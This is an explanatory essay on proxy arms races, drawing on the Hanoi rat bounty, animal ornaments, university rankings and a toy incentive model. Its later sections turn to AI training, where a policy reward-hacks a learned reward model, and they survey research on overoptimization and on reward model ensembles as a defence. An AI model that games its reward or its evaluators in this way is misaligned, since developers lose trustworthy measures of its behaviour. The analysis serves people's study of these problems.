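# How evolved and social systems contain proxy arms races, and how far AI training can do the same

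## What a proxy arms race is and what it takes to contain one

A proxy arms race is a contest between a judge who relies on an imperfect measure and others who gain by scoring well on it. They find ways to raise their scores without serving the measure's purpose, the judge changes the test, and they adapt again. Researchers have described such contests in mate choice, school testing, pay schemes and the training of artificial intelligence (AI). Some end with the measure useless, but many go on for a very long time with the measure still in use, as with school grades and peahens' choice of mates by their tails.

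French colonial officials in Hanoi started a short, disastrous proxy arms race in 1902, when they offered a bounty on rats. Brown rats had arrived on ships and trains and moved into the sewers the French built in the 1890s, and residents of the French Quarter complained of rats climbing out of their toilets. Plague was spreading from southern China, and researchers had recently learned that rat fleas carry it. The historian Michael Vann found the daily tallies of dead rats in a French archive in 1995. They show a few hundred a day in April, then often between 7,000 and 14,000, and over 20,000 on the worst day (Franceschini, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*). Officials didn't want thousands of dead rats delivered to city hall, so they asked for just the tails and paid about a penny each (Gilbert 2018, *Interview with Michael G. Vann*). Some three months later, they discovered live rats without tails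 outside the city. They then found farms in suburban villages, where people bred rats for the bounty, and a black market that brought in more from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

The accounts differ on some points. According to the radio programme Freakonomics, hired exterminators produced the high tallies of May and June before the public bounty began, in which case the farms contributed little or nothing to the record day. The ending is even less certain. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, write that people set their worthless rats free when the bounty programme closed and that the rat population surged. Vann instead describes people releasing docked rats to breed while the bounty was still running. Freakonomics does describe a mass release at the end of a bounty, but in a story about cobras in Delhi.

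John and colleagues compare cases like this one across neuroscience, economics and ecology, using a few terms that fit Hanoi well. The goal is the outcome somebody seeks, here fewer rats, and it is usually hard to observe directly. The proxy is the observable output that stands in for the goal, here the number of tails. The regulator is whoever or whatever rewards or selects by the proxy, here the colonial administration. The agents are those it rewards or selects, here the people bringing in tails. Gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, such as breeding rats to cut off their tails.

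None of these terms requires a mind. A peahen that mates with the male with the showiest tail is a regulator. On the usual view, her choice gets her healthier offspring, though she need not represent that aim. A peacock whose genes give him a showier tail without better health has gamed her proxy without planning to. Saying that people are gaming a proxy doesn't blame them either. John and colleagues keep the word in scare quotes because human agents may simply be responding sensibly to what they are paid for, and the villagers around Hanoi had little reason to care about an occupying power's targets. Whether a proxy has failed depends on whose goal one has in mind, and for the rat breeders the bounty worked very well. A goal can also be a proxy for a further goal, as when the administration wanted fewer rats because it wanted less plague.

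### Where the pressure comes from

The officials could not pay for the goal itself because a continuous census of sewer rats was not feasible. John and colleagues point out that even a perfect census would not have helped much, because a citywide total doesn't show which rat catcher deserves the money. Regulators also cannot foresee everything that agents may do in response to a reward, and having to choose between agents pushes them to reduce what they know to one ranking. They therefore nearly always rely on an imperfect proxy.

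An imperfect proxy can remain useful for years. According to John and colleagues, it comes under pressure when two conditions combine. First, the proxy has consequences for the agents, through payment, reinforcement or selection, so that high scores become more common. Higher stakes increase the pressure. Second, the system is complex enough to contain causal routes to the proxy that bypass the goal. Killing a sewer rat and handing in its tail raised the proxy and served the goal. Farming rats earned a cent per tail but did nothing against the rats in the sewers, while nobody would have been paid for blocking a hole in a sewer pipe, which would have served the goal. The city paid to encourage killing, but the payment also drew effort into farming and might have drawn it away from mending pipes.

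John and colleagues also conjecture that the more causal routes a system has, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to reach the goal. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously, but their reasons are fairly strong. Routes that raise only the proxy often take agents less effort than routes that serve both, because they skip the hard part. Agents don't need to be clever to find these routes, because random variation and selection will eventually turn them up. Rewarding the proxy can also change the conditions that made it reliable. Before 1902, a rat's tail was good evidence of a dead sewer rat, but the bounty then gave people a reason to breed rats.

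This pressure can make a proxy diverge from its goal, which is called proxy failure, but the failure may be partial or may not happen at all. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal causally that agents cannot fake them; biologists call such a trait an index signal. Other proxies stay useful as they inflate, because everyone's score rises and the ranking stays roughly the same. A regulator may also be able to tolerate a lot of noise. And when regulators themselves face selection, those with badly misleading proxies tend to lose out. John and colleagues treat the pressure as nearly universal but say that failure depends on the forces opposing it, so those forces deserve as much study as the failures.

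### The treadmill

The Hanoi rat scheme was barely an arms race. Officials changed the proxy once, from bodies to tails, to avoid piles of carcasses. This made gaming easier, since a rat can live without its tail. The scheme collapsed when they found the rat farms. In a full arms race, the regulator responds to gaming with new demands, and the agents find new ways to game those, over many rounds. The biologists Dakota McCoy and David Haig named this pattern the proxy treadmill in 2020, and John and colleagues, including McCoy, list three signs of it.

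Instability underlies both escalation and elaboration, because the agents never stop searching and no arrangement between them and the regulator stays settled for long. In escalation, agents find ways to produce more of the same proxy and regulators come to require more of it. Examples include the size of peacocks' tails, the number of publications a researcher needs for a post, and the enormous doses of hormone that human embryos release in early pregnancy. In elaboration, the regulator alters the proxy or adds others. Universities that no longer trust grades look at extracurricular activities, and those that no longer trust publication counts look at newer metrics, which people then learn to manipulate. John and colleagues retell an apocryphal story about a Soviet factory with a quota for the number of nails. The factory made masses of flimsy, useless nails, and when the planners switched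 the quota to weight, it made a single gigantic one.

A proxy arms race always involves a signal and someone who judges by it. A gazelle and a cheetah may drive each other to run faster, but neither judges the other by a signal, so theirs is a different kind of arms race. A proxy arms race can also be hard to leave. When Princeton University tried on its own to stop grade inflation, other universities did not follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it gave up the policy. A regulator that competes with other regulators may have to keep using a proxy it no longer trusts much.

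### A model with two kinds of effort

The two-effort model below uses simple arithmetic to help show where one might intervene. Its numbers are made up for illustration. The model is a variant of a case that the economist Robert Gibbons mentions in passing in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001), where one action adds to what the employer wants and a second adds only to the measure of performance.

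An agent chooses an amount of real work, e, and an amount of gaming, h. The regulator cares about e but can see only the proxy, P = e + h, and pays b for each unit of P. Real work costs the agent e²/2 and gaming costs h²/(2k), so each additional unit of either is harder than the last, and a higher k makes gaming easier. For typists on piece rates, k can be very high. Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

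The agent maximizes b(e + h) − e²/2 − h²/(2k). It adds real work until the extra reward from another unit, b, equals the extra penalty, e, so e = b. The same reasoning for gaming gives h = kb. The proxy is therefore b(1 + k), and real work makes up 1/(1 + k) of it. Suppose b = 1 and agents find better tricks, so that k rises from 0.25 to 4. Real work stays at 1 while the proxy rises from 1.25 to 5, an apparent fourfold improvement. Real work's share of the proxy falls from 80% to 20%.

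Demanding more of the same proxy does not fix this. An agent that has to reach a fixed P at the lowest cost splits its effort into one part real work and k parts gaming, however high the regulator sets the target. Raising the target alone therefore increases both real work and gaming without changing their ratio.

The model is optimistic for the regulator in one respect. Agents game in addition to doing real work, never instead of it, because the two costs are separate. Gibbons notes that an assumption of this sort leaves out the case where two activities compete for the agent's attention. In Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, cost depends on total effort, so better pay for one task pulls attention away from the rest. Under that assumption, easy gaming could push real work below 1. The model is pessimistic in another respect, since P would still rank agents correctly,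 inflated or not, if k were the same for all of them. A proxy misleads a regulator who wants to pick the best agents mainly when some of them are much better at gaming than others.

P alone is not enough to determine k. Hanoi's officials learned about the farms by coming across rats and villages, and could not have learned about them from the tally of tails. A bounty on wild pigs at Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, provides a better-documented example. From 2007 the post paid $40 a tail. Rob Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher the post had asked to monitor the effect, used tracking and trapping to estimate the initial population at around 1,000. He told Freakonomics that a year and a half later hunters had claimed bounties on more pigs than that, yet the density of pigs had gone up. The hunters' paperwork also placed dozens of kills in spots where, to his knowledge, nobody could have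 shot so many. Local meat processors recalled people asking to buy tails. How much of the count was gaming remains unclear. Few people on the post thought cheating was widespread, and the population may also have grown because a drought had just ended and the post was handing out cafeteria leftovers as bait, which fed the pigs very well. But without Holtfreter's separate estimate, the tail count would have suggested that the bounty was working.

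### Containment

Containment means keeping a proxy informative enough to use while agents keep optimizing it, without using too many resources. Those resources include whatever the regulator spends on checking and redesign, and the effort agents put into gaming. In the model, containment amounts to keeping the share 1/(1 + k) from falling too far while b stays high enough to motivate real work.

Containing a proxy arms race is a weaker aim than preventing gaming. A few tails from farmed rats among thousands from wild ones would have done Hanoi little harm, and a regulator that insisted on none might have spent more on inspectors than on bounties. Containment also differs from abandoning the proxy, which the French eventually did. According to Franceschini's interview, they found that quarantining the sick, burning belongings and homes, and seizing corpses worked better, but that these measures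 angered the population. Giving up a gamed measure removes the incentive to game it, but the regulator must then find another way to reach its goal.

Lowering the stakes is the remedy that economists have worked out most fully, and it is the easiest to confuse with containment. The economist George Baker showed in 2002 that the best strength of reward falls as the measure becomes more distorted, meaning less well aligned with what the employer values. Gibbons gives a compact version. Let the employer's benefit be f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measured performance g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are two actions with equal and separate costs. The reward rate that creates the most total value is then

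b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) cos θ,

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the vectors (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) and θ is the angle between them. If the actions that raise the measure are the ones that create value, θ is zero and the reward can be strong. At a right angle, paying for the measure buys nothing, and the best rate is zero. Gibbons, following Baker, draws a further lesson that people often miss: a measure can correlate closely with the goal and still be a poor thing to reward. A firm's earnings and its share price may move together because both follow the business cycle, yet a manager paid on earnings will neglect the long run. What counts is which actions the reward brings forth.

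In the two-effort model, if each unit of real work is worth 1 to the regulator, the best rate is 1/(1 + k). The payment only transfers value between the regulator and the agent, so the net value in the table is real work minus the agent's costs.

| How cheap gaming is (k) | Reward rate (b) | Real work | Gaming | Proxy | Real work's share | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 80% | 0.375 |
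| 0.25 | 0.8 (best) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 (best) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 20% | 0.1 |

When gaming takes little effort, cutting the reward from 1 to 0.2 is clearly right, since it turns a loss into a small gain. But the share of real work stays at 20% and the amount of it falls by four fifths, so the proxy is less harmful but no more informative. Holmström and Milgrom show that the extreme case, a fixed wage with no reward for measured performance, can be the best contract even where good measures of output exist.

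A regulator may also be unable to lower the stakes as far as it would like. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, observe that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus for test scores, because good scores make them look talented and may bring a raise later. Such career incentives also make Baker's rule fail in some cases. If an employer also watches an unofficial signal of quality, and people waste effort on improving that signal, stronger pay on the official measure can be worth having as a counterweight, even though that measure is distorted.

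The mechanisms that contain proxy races in nature and in institutions mostly act on gaming and leave b unchanged. Judging by several cues lowers k. If each trick raises only one cue, an agent needs several tricks to raise the whole score, so each unit of gaming becomes harder to produce. Keeping criteria secret, or changing them, lowers the return to h, because an agent has to prepare a trick in advance and gets b only if the trick happens to fit the criterion in force, whereas real work ought to count under any sensible criterion. These effects depend on the assumptions that no single trick raises every cue and that good work shows up whatever the test, and either may be false.

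Speed affects how k changes over time. Agents raise k as they learn, and a regulator lowers it by changing its test, which makes some of their tricks useless. The long-run level of k therefore depends on who moves faster. Auditing subtracts an expected penalty from the return on gaming. If m is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for each unit of gaming, the agent chooses h = k(b − m), or no gaming once m reaches b. With k = 4 and b = 1, an m of 0.75 cuts gaming from 4 to 1 and raises the share of real work from 20% to 50%. Real work stays at 1, whereas lowering b would reduce it.

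### How a reward model works

When developers train AI systems such as chatbots, a computer program often does the judging. The developers start with a language model that already writes fluently, and they want it to give answers that people would approve of on careful reflection. Nobody can write that goal as a formula, and training requires more answers than people can read, so the developers first train a reward model to stand in for the human judges. They have a language model write two or more answers to the same prompt, ask people (or another AI model) which is better, and collect many such comparisons. They use these to train the reward model to give each answer a single score, given its prompt. The usual recipe models the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores, and training adjusts the reward model to make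 the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the policy, the model whose behaviour they want to shape. The policy repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from the model they started with, which works somewhat like a lower b, since it holds back useful changes along with gaming.

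The training process is the regulator, the policy is the agent and the score is the proxy. Both of John and colleagues' conditions hold. The score determines the direction in which the policy's parameters move, and the policy can score highly without giving good answers. For example, if the judges favored answers for being long, flattering or confident, the reward model will probably have learned this preference, and the policy will drift toward such answers without anyone intending it. Past some point in training, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse by the standard that matters, which researchers call overoptimization. Within a single run, however, only the policy adapts, because the reward model usually stays fixed. The process becomes a race when the developers collect new judgments, train a new reward model and start again.

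## Judging by several cues at once

The officials in Hanoi counted only tails. A regulator that doubts its single measure can add others. Judging one quality by several imperfect cues together is called redundant assessment. A female bird does this if she judges a male's health by both the redness of his feathers and the vigour of his dance.

People also use several cues because they care about several qualities. An airline tests its pilots' eyesight and their knowledge of navigation because it needs both, and good eyesight is almost no evidence of skill with a map. If a pilot cheats on the eye test, the navigation test won't reveal his poor eyesight. When cues are redundant, one can reveal what another hides. A sick male bird with artificially red feathers still has to dance, and his dancing may show that he is sick. The same two cues may instead measure different qualities. If feathers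 reflect how well a male ate while he was growing them and the dance reflects his condition today, a female who cares about both periods learns two things.

### Noise and gaming

Redundancy has two benefits, which people often confuse. The first is that it averages out noise. Suppose each cue equals the true quality plus an error with variance σ², and the errors are independent. The average of m cues then has an error variance of σ²/m, so four cues halve the typical error. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m], which never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, four cues reduce the typical error by about 21%, and no number of cues could reduce it by more than about 29%.

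This benefit exists even when nobody is gaming the cues. Using several cues also makes gaming harder if each one takes a different trick to fake.

Using several cues can reduce noise without making gaming harder, and vice versa. Two examiners who mark the same essay make different slips, so averaging their marks reduces noise, but a candidate who recites a memorized essay may well fool them both. A dry summer could leave a healthy bird both dull and listless, so the errors in the two cues would be correlated, yet a trick that reddens his feathers wouldn't help him dance. The regulator can also learn much less in advance about gaming than about noise. It can estimate ρ from records it collected before anyone had a reason to game the cues, but those records don't contain the tricks that agents will find later.

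### The model with several cues

Suppose the regulator in the two-effort model pays b for each unit of the average of m cues, and real work, e, raises every cue equally. The agent can also game each cue separately, and raising cue i by hᵢ this way costs it hᵢ²/(2k). Another unit of hᵢ raises the average by only 1/m and so earns b/m. The agent stops when this equals the marginal cost, hᵢ/k, which gives hᵢ = kb/m. Gaming therefore adds kb/m to the score, compared with kb when there is a single cue. Real work stays at b, so its share of the score is 1/(1 + k/m).

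With b = 1, k = 4 and m = 4, real work makes up 50% of the score, up from 20% with one cue. The agent also wastes only 0.5 on gaming, down from 2. If each unit of real work is worth 1, the regulator's best reward rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so it gets more than twice as much real work as it would by lowering the reward on a single gamed cue.

The gain from using several cues disappears if one trick moves them all. Gaming then adds kb again, and real work falls back to 20% of the score however many cues there are. Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose that, besides the separate tricks with k = 4, agents have a shared trick with an ease of 1. Gaming then adds b(1 + 4/m). With four cues, real work makes up 33% of the score, and no number of cues can raise it above 50%. Beyond the first few cues, a regulator gains more from adding one cue that the shared trick doesn't affect than from adding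 many that it does. Blind spots shared by several AI judges would act like a shared trick.

A regulator could also go by the weakest cue, either by paying for the lowest reading or by requiring every cue to pass. If all the cues are equally easy to game, the agent games as much as it does under averaging. It lifts all the cues together at a cost of mh²/(2k) and stops at h = kb/m, as before. The weakest-cue rule makes a difference when some cues are much easier to game than others. Suppose the four values of k are 13, 1, 1 and 1, which still average 4. Under the averaging rule, gaming adds 1 to the score, and over 80% of that comes through the easy cue. Under the weakest-cue rule, the agent gains nothing by pushing the easy cue above the others, so the three hard cues limit how much it can gain by gaming.

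| Cues and tricks (b = 1) | Real work's share, average of cues | Real work's share, weakest cue |
|---|---|---|
| One cue, k = 4 | 20% | 20% |
| Four cues, one trick moves them all, k = 4 | 20% | 20% |
| Four cues, separate tricks, k = 4 for each | 50% | 50% |
| Four cues, separate tricks, k = 13, 1, 1 and 1 | 50% | 75% |

Adding a cue to a plain average can make the score easier to game. If four cues each have k = 4, for example, a fifth does this whenever its k is above 9. The regulator can avoid this by weighting each cue in proportion to 1/k, which gives exactly the same protection as the weakest-cue rule. But the regulator would then need to know how easy each cue is to game, which the weakest-cue rule doesn't require.

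The weakest-cue rule does badly with noise, however. A good candidate who passes each of four independent tests 90% of the time passes all four only 66% of the time. If the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the lowest of four readings has a standard deviation about 40% larger than that of their average. The rule also penalizes agents whose strengths are uneven. A regulator should average the cues if it worries mainly about bad luck, but has reason to look at the minimum if it suspects that a single cue is very soft.

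### Why animals have more than one ornament

Males of many species have several ornaments, and biologists have proposed two of the three main explanations as follows. The multiple-message hypothesis is that each ornament reflects a different property of the male. The redundant-signal hypothesis, which the biologist Rufus Johnstone calls the backup-signal hypothesis, is that each ornament is a partial sign of the same overall condition, so a female who looks at all of them gets a better estimate. If the redundant-signal hypothesis is right, females should give the ornaments equal attention, and several ornaments should be most common where females can easily compare males closely.

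The unreliable-signal hypothesis holds that some ornaments are poor guides to a male's condition and persist because they burden males little and females retain a weak preference for them. If so, multiple ornaments should be most common in species with the fiercest sexual competition, such as those whose males gather at display grounds. Ornaments should also depend less on condition in species that have several than in species that have one. Comparisons of feather ornaments across bird species support both predictions.

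That complicates a prediction in McCoy and Haig's *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, which is that females will rely on several independent signals of quality where the stakes are especially high, as when very few males get to mate. They plausibly suggest that a show of vigour is harder to fake if the male has to sing, drum and move his whole body. The bird data fit the prediction in that ornaments do accumulate under intense competition. But if those ornaments depend only weakly on condition, many of them don't work as tests of it. Counting ornaments therefore can't show that females have contained the race, because the proxy treadmill itself could leave a species with one informative new signal and several old ones that no longer indicate quality.

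Female choice is hard to study experimentally because a male in good condition may be redder, larger and more energetic all at once. Künzler and Bakker (2001), in *Female preferences for single and combined traits in computer animated stickleback males*, noted that almost nobody had compared choices based on combinations of traits with choices based on single ones. They tested female three-spined sticklebacks with computer-animated males, which let them change one trait and hold the rest fixed. Experiments on a range of species, including one on men's choices among women, have found independent preferences for several signals. All three hypotheses predict that result, though, so it does little to decide between them. Such experiments show which cues the choosers respond to, but finding out whether a cue still tracks health requires measuring the males' health.

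An extra signal may be useful even if it carries no information about the male. In laboratory studies, subjects respond more readily to two stimuli than to one, and adding an uninformative stimulus can improve their performance with an informative one. A bright patch of feathers might help a female notice a dance without being evidence of the dancer's health, but it would not make the dance harder to fake.

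A single trick can also sometimes defeat two cues. Male nursery web spiders court females with gifts wrapped in silk, and researchers have suggested that either the gift or the silk is an honest sign of quality. McCoy and Haig cite a study in which males offered worthless gifts in 58% of field trials and 85% of laboratory trials. The males wrapped the worthless gifts in more silk, which hid the contents and kept the females feeding longer, giving the males time to mate. The extra silk raises one cue and hides the other, a possibility that the two-effort model leaves out.

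### Cues that outlive their usefulness

A cue may remain in use for generations after it stops being informative. McCoy and Haig use the term "aesthetic residue" for a display trait that no longer indicates quality but persists because giving it up would be a disadvantage.

Their example is a bird whose females judge males by how red their feathers are. Some males evolve feather structures that make them look 25% redder without being any healthier. The females might respond by requiring more redness, or by adding a test, such as how vigorously the male dances. But a female is at a disadvantage if she alone stops choosing males for redness. If she mates with a dull but healthy male, her sons are likely to be dull too, and most other females will still prefer red males. The geneticist Ronald Fisher recognized this conservative force in the early twentieth century. Because of it, the preference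 for red can persist after redness stops indicating health, and males end up having to be red and dance well.

Princeton ran into the same problem when it tried, alone, to deflate its grades from 2004 to 2014. Critics pointed out that low grades could hurt its students when they applied for jobs, because employers were still comparing them with graduates of other universities. Those being judged also bear a burden. McCoy and Haig give the example of automated Twitter accounts, which have to keep producing old, degraded signs of being human as well as the newer ones, or detection software will catch them. John and colleagues add that poor proxies may also persist because regulators face little pressure to improve, or because a better measure may cost more than it is worth.

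Residue can undo the benefit of redundancy. Suppose two cues go dead in the four-cue case with separate tricks (b = 1, k = 4), meaning that gaming still raises them but real work doesn't. Since real work now moves only half the cues, the agent cuts it from 1 to 0.5, and it contributes 0.25 to the score. Gaming still contributes 1. Real work's share of the score falls from 50% to 20%, the same as with a single cue. If the regulator dropped the two dead cues, the share would rise to 33% and real work would return to 1. Residue on which every agent scores the same does less harm to the ranking, but agents still have to spend resources on it.

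### Multiple indicators in institutions

The psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. His *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) urged governments to try out social programmes and keep or discard them based on their performance on "multiple imperfect criteria". He later wrote that he and many other commentators assumed several indicators would ease this problem, and he acknowledged that the management scholar V. F. Ridgway doubted it. McCoy and Haig cite Campbell for their prediction about high stakes, so the biological and social versions of the advice to use several cues are not independent findings.

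In 1956, Ridgway raised doubts about judging people on several separate measures. As Martin, an accountant, summarizes them, the person being judged has to guess whether a gain on one measure is worth a loss on another. A composite score removes the guesswork by giving each measure an explicit weight. But if the weights are published, anyone can use them to work out the easiest way to gain a point.

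The accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie strengthened the case for extra measures in 1994 by analyzing contracts in which an employer combines several measures, both to reduce the noise in an employee's pay and to correct a distorted balance of effort. Combining measures can correct the balance even if none of them is good. Suppose measure A equals e + h and measure B equals e + 3h, where e is real work and h is gaming, as before. B is the worse measure, since gaming moves it three times as much. But paying on 1.5A − 0.5B leaves only e, because the employer is using B to estimate the gaming in A and subtract it.

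The correction makes the employee's pay depend more on luck. If A and B have independent errors of equal variance, the combination has five times the error variance of their plain average. *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* shows more generally that an employer with enough informative measures can always induce undistorted effort, but that this is optimal only if the same combination also gives the most precise evaluation. The employer also has to know how strongly gaming moves each measure. A new trick that raises A by 2 units and B by 1 would earn the employee 2.5 times the reward rate, more than it would earn if the employer paid on A alone.

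Columbia University's place in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American universities is a warning about composite measures. The ranking combined more than a dozen components, including graduation rates, class sizes, spending and a survey of reputation, and the universities supplied many of the figures themselves. Columbia climbed from 18th in 1988 to joint second in 2021. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, compared the figures it had submitted with other information the university had made public. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but Thaddeus estimated from the class directory that the share was between 63% and 67%. Columbia had also reported spending $3.1 billion on instruction, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined, and he argued that a large part of this was the cost of treating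 patients.

Columbia later lowered its class-size figure to 57% and said that it had relied on outdated or incorrect methods. That September *U.S. News* ranked it 18th. The fall doesn't show exactly how much the wrong figures had helped, because Columbia submitted no data that year and *U.S. News* had to use other sources. Nobody need have intended to deceive, but the case shows which parts of a composite are easy to inflate. Class size counted for 8% of the total and spending for 10%. Splitting hundreds of classes would have been expensive, whereas counting them more generously cost almost nothing. The reputation survey counted for 20%, but officials at other universities filled it in, and Columbia had no easy way to change their answers.

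### Whether a weighted total is still one proxy

One objection is that several cues provide no real redundancy, because a regulator that combines them is back to using one proxy. John and colleagues argue that if a regulator chooses consistently, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, it can place all the agents in a single order, which numbers can represent. The weighted total of the cues is one such set of numbers, and the agents will pursue it just as they would pursue a count of tails.

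This is correct, but it doesn't show that redundancy achieves nothing. John and colleagues themselves note that the single number may summarize a lot of information, and how easy it is to game depends on what goes into it. In the two-effort model, the average of four cues with separate tricks and a lone cue are each one proxy, but the average has an effective k of 1 and the lone cue has a k of 4. The objection does show that a regulator shouldn't feel safe just because it uses many indicators. Agents will look for the easiest way to raise the total, and a long list of indicators may contain a very easy one.

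A regulator that never adds up its cues can still give agents a combined score to aim for. If it judges by one cue drawn at random, an agent that cares only about its average reward has the same incentives as if it were rewarded on the average of the cues. If it states no weights, like an admissions office that says it considers the whole person, its choices still imply a ranking as long as they are at all consistent. John and colleagues point out that researchers can infer this implicit proxy from the regulator's choices. Applicants can try to do the same by studying who got in.

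## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of reward models is the nearest thing in AI training to judging by several cues. Developers train several reward models, have each score every answer, and combine the scores into a single reward. They hope that when one model scores a bad answer too highly, the others will score it accurately.

### Measuring overoptimization

Testing this requires a separate measure of how good the answers really are, and paying people to judge enough of them is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, a design that many later experiments copied. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million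 and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized answers against a small model's score and tracked the gold score, which was not used directly in the optimization.

They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n selection, which involves no further training. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimized model is than the starting model to give an answer, averaged over the optimized model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

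The gold scores followed two simple curves:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method, and they can vary with the reward model's size and training data. Roughly, α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

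Larger reward models had a smaller β, and halving β in the best-of-n formula doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak. More training data also helped. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping early.

That work used models from the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. Extra comparisons therefore bring small returns, since going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 11%. In their theoretical model, this limit holds no matter how developers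 turn the comparisons into a score, so it would apply to an ensemble too. Training five reward models on the same comparisons may make better use of them, but it adds no information about what people want.

### Combining the scores

Each reward model scores the policy's answer based on the prompt and the answer, and a fixed rule combines the scores into the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules. The mean rule averages the scores, and the worst-case rule takes the lowest. The disagreement-penalty rule takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, where λ is a number the developers choose. The table shows the result of each rule for made-up scores from five models, with λ = 0.5.

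| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Poor answer that one model overrates | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Poor answer that all five overrate | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

When the scores are averaged, one badly mistaken model can put a poor answer ahead of the good one. The other two rules prevent this. But all three rules favor the answer that every model overrates, because its scores look just like those of an excellent answer.

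The rules also need scores with a common zero point. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a reward model could score every answer to a prompt 3 points lower without changing its predictions. Under the worst-case rule, that model alone would probably set the reward for every answer to the prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

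### How correlation limits the average

The formula for noisy cues also applies to reward models. If a single model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the average of n models has an error variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The first term in the brackets comes from an error c that all the models share, and the second from an error u specific to each. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, five models cut the error variance from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5. A set of n correlated models reduces the variance as much as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and an unlimited number to 2.

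*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) connects this variance to the effect of searching for high scores. Suppose a search picks the highest-scoring of K answers and the errors have thin tails, as normally distributed errors do. The average score then overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most about √(2v ln K) in expectation, where v is the error variance of the average. For a single model with v = 1 and a search over 100 answers, the bound is about 3. With five such models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the search can cover about 2,150 answers before the bound gets that high. With five independent models it could cover 10 billion, so correlation removes most of the protection that five models could offer against a wide search.

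Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal the shared error. If any answer's true quality were one point lower and every model's error on it were one point higher, all its scores would stay the same. Disagreement between the models reflects only the u part. It may help developers choose which answers people should judge next, but agreement is no evidence that c is small.

Noise also can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. They show that if a proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a fixed share of each extra point of proxy score is real improvement. If the two variances are equal, that share is 50%. Averaging five models would raise it to about 63% if their errors were half-correlated, and to 83% if their errors were independent. Under these assumptions the gold score always rises with the proxy score, but in the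 experiments it eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. An ensemble can prevent the fall only if its members differ in how they score unfamiliar answers.

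### Ensembles that differ only by random seed

Coste and colleagues copied the gold-model design using openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 1.4 billion, and their reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. To make an ensemble, they trained the same reward model five times on identical data with different random seeds. The seeds changed only the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human judges often disagree at about that rate.

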